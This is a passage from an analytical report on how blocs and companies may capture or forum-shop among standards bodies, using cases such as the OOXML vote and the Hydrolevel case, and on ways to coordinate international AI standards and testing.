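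In the same data, people based in China were 19% of 3GPP attendees but only 8% of chairs in 2014–2017, while Europeans were 34% of attendees and 59% of chairs. Baron and Kanevskaia found in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* that China's share of chairs was also lower than its share of attendees at the IETF and in IEEE's Wi-Fi group. Huawei had more chairs than its attendance would suggest, but so did other large companies.

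Studies of ISO and the IEC seem to disagree about China. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* calls China the most active participant across the two organisations and reports that its leadership positions have multiplied between five and 17 times over a few decades. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) judged that China's representation in standards bodies was far from disproportionate. Both could be right, since a country that goes from two posts to 34 has 17 times as many but may still hold a modest share of several hundred. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, warns in *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) that holding a post isn't the same as having power, though a chair can shape the agenda and the order of speakers.

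None of these studies measures whether Chinese participants moved a text away from what others wanted. They are useful mainly as baselines for the first two kinds of evidence, attendance and posts.

### The vote on Microsoft's document format

The best-known accusation of capture in ISO and the IEC concerns Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format behind Microsoft Word and Excel. Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted it to JTC 1 for fast-track approval. National bodies had five months to review the draft of about 6,000 pages before voting closed in September 2007. ISO had already published a rival format, OpenDocument, whose supporters, including IBM, campaigned against OOXML.

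Shortly before the vote on OOXML, the number of participating members in JTC 1 rose from 30 to 41. The 11 new participating members included Cyprus, Jamaica, Lebanon and Malta, which had not been prominent in the committee before. Nine of the 11 voted yes. All 11 could have voted without upgrading their membership, but the upgrade made their votes count toward the two-thirds that OOXML needed from participating members.

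OOXML still failed at first. In February 2008, delegates met in Geneva for five days to consider more than 1,000 proposed responses to the comments. They decided most of the responses by written ballot, without discussing them individually. National bodies then had until the end of March to change their votes, and OOXML passed.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating members for and against | 17 to 15 | 24 to 8 |
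| Share in favour (two-thirds needed) | 53% | 75% |
| Same share without the 11 newcomers | 36% | 73% |
| All national bodies against (one-quarter allowed) | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

The newcomers raised support for OOXML from 36% to 53% in September, but it still lost that vote. In March they made almost no difference, and it would have passed without them. The votes that mattered came from longtime members, with the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom all moving from no to yes.

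To learn why, an observer would have to look inside each country. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee just before its 2007 vote and produced a majority in favour. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, and said the offer broke its policy. The Swedish standards body annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. In Norway, most members of the technical committee opposed approval in 2008, but the standards body's management voted yes, and thirteen committee members later resigned.

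Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, citing the rushed decisions in Geneva among other complaints. The governing boards of ISO and the IEC declined to take the appeals further in August 2008, and the standard came out that November.

The draft standard's text clearly shows Microsoft's influence. Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't, because Microsoft had copied the mistake from an older spreadsheet to keep files compatible. The draft required the same mistake. After objections, the final version kept it for old documents but also defined a stricter format without it. The final standard kept almost all of Microsoft's technology, but opponents won changes.

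The Swedish evidence shows an attempt to pack a national committee. It is less clear whether Microsoft captured the international process, because some countries may have changed their votes because of the revisions. Norway is the best evidence for the accusation, since its vote went against most of its own experts, but it was only one vote. An observer with only the international totals would have suspected Jamaica but not Norway.

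### False alarms

Most warning signs of capture have innocent explanations, so false alarms would be common even with a fairly good test. Suppose five of 100 committees are captured, and a test detects four of them but also flags 19 (20%) of the other 95. Only four of the 23 alarms, or about 17%, would be correct. More kinds of evidence help only if they are partly independent. Attendance and leadership posts aren't, because people who attend often are more likely to become chairs.

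A bloc may also dominate a subject that nobody else cares about. If Chinese companies write a standard on how robots share computing power because only they need it, the concentration index will be close to 1, but the other members may be content. That may change if a government later makes the standard compulsory, but by then the text will be finished.

### What the measures miss

Hidden affiliations make a bloc look smaller than it is. A multinational can join a national body in every country where it has an office. *Bias baked in* reports that JTC 21 meetings identify speakers only by name and country. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar views and turned out to "have the same line manager". Sources also said large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office.

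Baron and Kanevskaia dealt with subsidiaries by assigning each person to the company that ultimately owned their employer. Suppose 12 national delegations each have a different head, and four of those heads work for subsidiaries of one company. Their posts look like 12 equal blocs when counted by country, but are equivalent to only six when counted by ultimate owner. Ownership records won't show a consultant's clients or an agreement between separate companies. In 2016, IEEE investigated a complaint of dominance over 802.11ax, the standard behind Wi-Fi 6, but few outsiders could have assembled the evidence for such a case.

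If a bloc controls the agenda, there may be no vote to count. When organisers in Frankfurt removed China's WAPI proposal from the agenda, for example, no ballot recorded the decision. A more extreme case reached the US Supreme Court in 1982 as *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. An executive at its main competitor was vice-chair of the engineering society's committee on heating boilers. He and the committee's chair helped prepare a letter asking whether a device like Hydrolevel's met the society's safety code. The chair then drafted the society's reply, which implied that it didn't, and the competitor's sales staff showed the reply to customers.

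The court held the society liable under antitrust law. Two people had in effect changed the meaning of a safety standard without rewording it or holding a vote. Someone who monitored only drafts and ballots would have missed this. AI standards could be vulnerable in the same way, since somebody will have to decide what a phrase such as "usable help" covers.

Silence is the hardest sign to interpret. Members may say nothing because they agree, because they haven't understood the text, or because they depend on the bloc and don't want to offend it. According to the expert who worked in both committees, nobody in SC 42 challenged the ISO definition of risk, which lets a company weigh profits against harm, until people saw it "in a regulatory frame" at JTC 21. That silence therefore wasn't good evidence that everyone later affected accepted the definition. But it didn't necessarily indicate capture,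 since the members may have reused the wording of ISO 31000.

An observer can test whether silence in one committee means agreement by comparing that committee with others. If the same text passes without comment in one and meets strong objections in another, the observer can ask who was missing from the first. For instance, campaign groups with a right to join JTC 21's discussions don't automatically get a place in SC 42.

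### A procedure for an outside observer

An observer should begin with a disputed passage, such as the change in the cyberattack test's limit from 1% to 5%, rather than with a suspected bloc. Before collecting any data, the observer should write down how people will be grouped into blocs, once by country and once by ultimate owner, and decide what result would count against capture. Otherwise the observer could easily keep regrouping people until one bloc looks dominant.

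The observer next works out who gains from the change. If the developers' models fail between 2% and 4% of the time, a 5% limit lets them pass a test they would otherwise fail. If the models all fail less than 0.5% of the time, they would pass under either limit, and the developers had little reason to push for the change. The observer also compares successive drafts to find when the limit changed, and looks for the 5% figure in the developers' earlier policies or their governments' standards.

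After that, the observer needs the objections to the change and the committee's replies. A reply with data that critics can check suggests persuasion. The case for capture is stronger if the committee gave no reason or the convenor ended the discussion early. Attendance, committee posts and votes then help to show whether the bloc had the means to get its way. If there was a vote, the observer should apply the test used for OOXML, which is to remove the suspicious votes and check whether the result changes.

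Finally, the observer should ask people who lost the argument, and people who never joined it, what text they would have accepted. Their answers are the best available evidence of what the body would have adopted without the bloc's influence, though losers have their own reasons to allege capture. If they say that 5% seemed reasonable once they saw the grading data, the accusation fails, even if many developers took part. If several unconnected members say they wanted 1%, raised objections and got no answer, and the 5% matches a developer's earlier policy, the observer has a strong case.

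Much of this data is hard to get. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts partly because there is so little public information on who proposes and drafts standards. The bodies differ considerably in what they normally publish:

| Body | Usually public | Usually closed or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Member countries, chair, secretariat, stage of each project | Experts' employers, attendance, comments, most votes by country |
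| ITU | Recommendations, study group leaders, editors of current projects | Many members' contributions and meeting papers |
| IEEE | Project approvals and names of voters in many finished standards; minutes and attendance in some groups | Individual votes; drafts are for sale |
| CEN-CENELEC | Work programme; drafts at the enquiry stage, often for sale | Experts' employers, minutes, working drafts |
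| NIST | Drafts and, in many cases, the comments received | Internal discussions |
| TC260 | Drafts for comment; organisations and people who drafted each final standard | Working group debates, and reasons for rejecting comments |
| UN General Assembly | Resolutions and recorded votes by country | Informal negotiations, including most of those that end without a vote |

An observer could quite easily find out which organisations drafted a Chinese standard but would struggle to learn whom they overruled. For an ISO standard, even the drafting organisations are hard to identify, because the public record lists the countries on a committee but rarely the employers of the people who wrote the text.

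JTC 21 is especially difficult. The Commission says that even the internal platform identifies experts only by the national body that appointed them.

One substitute is the information that the French, British and Dutch standards bodies have published about their AI committees, which Corporate Europe Observatory used to count their members. In Britain, two of 89 members came from civil society, and in the Netherlands, 30 of 52 came from industry. Another is the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which reports on JTC 21's progress. An observer could also submit an objection to the 5% limit during the public enquiry, ask others to share their objections, and see which ones changed the next draft.

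## Whether competition between bodies helps or harms, and what can restrain it

Campaigners who lose to a dominant bloc in one committee can take their case to another body, but the bloc can follow them there, usually with more staff. Having several bodies therefore tends to help better-staffed groups more. Someone also has to reconcile the definitions that the different bodies produce.

### The costs of having many bodies

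ISO, NIST, the ITU, IEEE and the OECD each have their own vocabulary for risk and evidence. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, these vocabularies only partly overlap, and translating between them is slow and error-prone, so test results are hard to compare across borders. Matching every pair of the five would take ten translations. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a dialogue in which some participants argued that this kind of work falls hardest on small organisations and public bodies.

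Duplicated tests cost money and can keep acceptable models off the market. Suppose five countries each run their own version of a cyberattack test, and a model that deserves to pass has a 90% chance of passing each one. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all five is only 59%. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that AI companies won't want to repeat evaluations that produce the same evidence. Companies therefore have a reason to support a common test if they expect to pass it.

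Competition for sponsors can also make texts more lenient. In Lerner and Tirole's model, users limit this by distrusting a body that approves too much, but that check is weak when the people at risk don't choose the test. A single text wouldn't necessarily be stricter. Participants in the same dialogue warned that harmonisation can pull standards toward what the least willing member will accept. It is hard to say which effect is larger for AI, since few committees have set thresholds that can be compared.

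There is better evidence that standards work excludes newcomers and civil society groups. One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in standards work. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Each additional body makes the exclusion worse, because a group that can follow only one committee has to guess which one will matter.

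### What several bodies can do better

Small groups can act quickly. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, governments and companies had produced the White House's voluntary commitments, the Bletchley Declaration and a code of conduct from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. None of these texts set a maximum failure rate for a model, which is partly why they were quick to negotiate.

Several bodies can also try different approaches. If one permits a 1% failure rate and another 5%, regulators could eventually compare the harm that followed. They would need reliable incident reports and would have to account for differences between the models and their users.

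Specialisation is another advantage. One government institute could concentrate on biological risks while another studied how models work internally. Different rules may also serve the same purpose. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examined 327 documents from the African Union, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific groupings, and found that they often pursued similar aims by different means, which it calls "functional equivalence". To reduce bias, for example, the African Union relies on more representative data, while the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum uses supervised trials of new rules and products. But policy documents are better evidence of what governments intend than of what their rules achieve, and rules that set different limits, such as 1% and 5%, are not equivalent in any useful sense.

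Changing forums can also break a deadlock. Campaigners against landmines gave up on slow UN arms talks and worked with sympathetic governments on a separate agreement, the Ottawa Treaty. It banned landmines for countries that joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

### Would one central body do better?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, examined the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. They concluded that a well-designed central body could reduce costs and deter forum shopping, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in the Brookings Institution's *Network architecture for global AI policy*, oppose centralisation more firmly. They consider it premature and prefer a network of many bodies, in which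 others can carry on if one fails.

The World Trade Organization is the main example of a strong central body in Cihon and colleagues' article. Its rules were so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures that might conflict with them. The example applies poorly to AI because the WTO had American support when it was founded, whereas the United States now rejects global governance of AI. The WTO's later loss of a working Appellate Body also shows how much a central institution depends on its most powerful members.

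From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the switch created a serious problem for climate agreements. Governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment to phase them down. AI bodies could undermine one another in a similar way if, for example, one required companies to publish their test questions and another required them to keep the questions secret.

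Trade talks have slowed as they added members and subjects, which could happen in a network of bodies as well as in a central one. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26% in 1947. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties, but it also covered services and intellectual property. Because both negotiations took place in the same forum, the difference between them is limited evidence that central bodies are slow.

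Cihon and colleagues also cite research suggesting that central agreements on new technology are especially difficult when a few states have much more at stake than the rest. This applies to AI. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, as reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

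Kerry and colleagues rely mainly on the example of the internet, which has no central governing body. They cite ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, but ICANN is itself a central body for that task, so it is better evidence for dividing up the work than for letting several bodies do the same work. Internet engineers also have to agree on standards because their equipment won't connect otherwise. A chatbot works equally well whichever safety test it has passed, so its developer has much less reason to compromise.

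Their other main example concerns AI directly. Japan raised the subject at the G7 in 2016, the OECD adopted principles in 2019, and the G20 drew on them. The G7 then wrote its code of conduct in 2023, and the OECD developed a way for companies to report on how they follow it. This is good evidence that bodies can build on one another's texts. But the governments that started the process were allies, and China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. By June 2026, even the G7 leaders had left the process out of their declarations.

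The network may instead split in two. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories. Some participants in a Brookings dialogue that month feared that the two initiatives would deepen the division, and thought the United States and China might develop separate standards for AI agents.

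Brookings receives donations from Meta and Microsoft, which have the resources to work in many forums, though it says that donations didn't influence the article. Kerry and colleagues are probably right that no central body with real authority is achievable. Cihon and colleagues also expected fragmentation to persist. They proposed monitoring whether the bodies contradict one another, coordinate their work and fill gaps. This could use expert surveys and software that compares texts. The software might detect two conflicting definitions of "robust", but someone would still have to work out which models pass under each.

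### The Seoul Statement

ISO and the IEC have already eliminated much of the competition between themselves on AI by sharing a committee, SC 42, so a company can't play one off against the other there. The ITU also partners with them through the World Standards Cooperation, but it keeps its own study groups and voting rules.

On 2 December 2025 the three organisations issued the Seoul Statement, which ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reproduces in full. They promised to consider AI's social effects when writing standards, to improve their understanding of how standards affect human rights, to involve a wider range of people, and to work with companies and governments on training. ISO called the three mandates "complementary" in its announcement, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

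The Statement does not give the bodies a shared definition of safe AI, divide subjects between them or set out a procedure for settling overlaps. If SC 42 rejected the company's cyberattack test, the company could take the test to the ITU without breaking any of the promises. The Statement also did not require the ITU to check for overlap with ISO's robotics committee before creating its focus group on embodied AI eleven weeks later.

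A stronger arrangement would be for the three organisations to publish a common text on AI testing, as they have done before, for example with the JPEG image standard. Sponsors could then no longer choose between them on AI testing, though they could still go to IEEE or any new industry body.

### The shared database

The AI Standards Exchange Database, which the ITU launched with ISO, the IEC and other partners in July 2025, makes overlapping work easier to find. At the launch, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said governments and industries were often confused by the number of standards, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). The database began with more than 700 standards and related publications, and ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now lists more than 870. Users can search by industry and what the AI system does, and the results include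 work still in progress.

A national body could use the database to discover that a proposed test already has a rival elsewhere. But the database stores only links, and some lead to texts that readers have to buy, so comparing two definitions may still cost money. It also lists only published and current work, so it would normally omit proposals that a committee rejected, the information users most need to detect forum shopping. The organisations could add it by asking every sponsor where else it had submitted the same text and what happened there.

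### Accepting one another's test results

Countries can reduce duplicated testing by accepting results from one another's laboratories. An accreditation body checks that a laboratory is competent, and accreditation bodies from other countries check the accreditation body. These checks let regulators accept results across borders, according to NATA, an Australian accreditation body (*Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated V1.0*, 2026). On 1 January 2026, a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, took over the worldwide system from two predecessors, one of which announced the change (IAF, 2026).

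Countries can use the same test results without agreeing on a threshold. If a laboratory in Singapore records six failures in 1,000 trials, a regulator with a 1% limit can approve the model and one with a 0.5% limit can reject it, and neither has to repeat the test. They only need to agree on what counts as a failure and trust the laboratory's count.

But recognition can create a new kind of forum shopping if a developer can choose among laboratories and hide failed results. In the table below, an acceptable model has a 90% chance of passing at each of five laboratories, a dangerous model has a 5% chance at each, and the results are independent.

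| Rule | Acceptable model approved | Dangerous model approved |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass at all five laboratories | 59% | Almost never |
| Must pass at one assigned laboratory | 90% | 5% |
| May try all five and report only a pass | Almost always | 23% |

Regulators could prevent the last outcome by assigning the laboratory or requiring developers to register every test in advance.

For now, AI regulators have few results to recognise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions on checking AI allowed self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party; some allowed both. The jurisdictions tended to name similar kinds of test without setting thresholds. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appeared only four times. Singapore has begun accrediting outside testers, but ISO and the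 IEC's guidance on designing AI certification schemes was still a draft in November 2026, according to OIML's *International Standards on AI*.

Accreditation also doesn't oblige anyone to accept a result. The German accreditation body DAkkS points out that mutual recognition applies only if a country refers to the worldwide arrangement in law or private parties agree to it by contract.

### Helping poorer participants take part

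Rules on balanced membership, such as IEEE's one-third limit on each category of voter, can stop one interest from dominating a committee, but they can't bring in people who are unable to attend. ISO's president said in 2025 that a third of SC 42's members came from developing countries, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that members from poorer countries often abstain because they take less part in the work.

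Abstentions reduce the number of votes needed to block a standard. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 vote on a draft at the enquiry stage, and nobody else does, opponents need 13 votes to stop it. If 16 of those members abstain, opponents need only nine. A bloc too small to defeat a safety test in a full vote could therefore defeat it when other countries abstain because they lacked the resources to study the draft.

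Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, along with better training. Continuity matters because occasional attendees tend to reopen questions the committee had nearly settled. Some interviewees said efforts to widen participation had slowed the work for this reason. Paying one expert to stay for three years may therefore do more good than paying six to attend one meeting each.

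If AI companies pay for the grants, recipients may hesitate to oppose them. A public fund would be safer, but in 2024 the UN General Assembly declined to support a proposed fund for AI training and access that the UN Secretariat would manage. Members instead called for partnerships and the use of existing programmes, according to Kerry and colleagues.

More equal participation could also change what the bodies work on. In the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, only governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A committee with more delegates from poorer countries might therefore spend less time on the cyberattack test and more on access to AI, and that result would be hard to call less legitimate.

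### The Oxford partnership proposal

Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, propose different jobs for established and newer bodies. ISO, the IEC and the ITU would write general standards on subjects that experts already understand well. Government safety institutes and industry groups would write detailed specifications for new problems and update them as models change.

For the cyberattack test, an SC 42 standard could require developers to test every major release, use independent graders and report all attempts. A specialist institute would choose the prompts and replace them regularly. SC 42 wouldn't need a new vote each time attackers changed their methods, and the institute's test would gain the authority of an international standard.

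The arrangement is meant to reduce forum shopping by stopping the bodies from producing rival documents on the same subject. A developer that disliked the institute's test could not get an alternative from SC 42, which would refer back to the institute. This could work well if SC 42 named one partner for each subject. If it accepted any competent partner, developers would shop among the partners, and an industry group they funded might be more lenient than a government institute.

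Deciding who should set the threshold is harder. If SC 42 sets the 1% limit, agreement may take years. If the institute sets it, a small specialist staff decides what risk is acceptable, and other countries and the public get no vote. Roberts and Ziosi's distinction between general and detailed work doesn't settle this, because a threshold is both a technical detail and a political choice.

Some of the necessary links already exist. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, have liaisons with SC 42. But SC 42's ties with the government institutes appeared weak when Roberts and Ziosi wrote. Their interviews were about bias in language models, on which countries' laws differ. Agreement may be easier on cyberattacks, where more governments want to prevent the same harm.

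### Actors that want no common definition

All these restraints depend on willing participants. No partnership between standards bodies can overrule a government that rejects international regulation of AI, as the United States does. WTO rules don't solve this problem, because they affect how a country regulates products but don't require it to regulate AI.

Weakening a text to attract a reluctant state is risky. Cihon and colleagues describe how negotiators left most legal obligations out of the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later withdrew, but the other countries kept the weaker agreement.

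Willing governments can go ahead without the reluctant ones, as they did on landmines. They would have some influence over AI companies based elsewhere, because they could require a test before a model goes on sale in their markets. A developer that earns $2 billion a year in those countries will usually pay $20 million for a test. But it could still sell an untested version elsewhere, and Roberts and Ziosi consider it uncertain whether companies will follow the EU's AI standards outside Europe.

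A company that wants no definition may do better to join the committee and prolong the argument. Grants, databases and joint statements do little to prevent this, because the company can keep objecting without breaking any rule. A deadline would help if a strict fallback text took effect whenever the committee missed it, because delay would then hurt the company. The EU has the power to write such a text for high-risk AI, but when the standards were late, it postponed the companies' duties instead.
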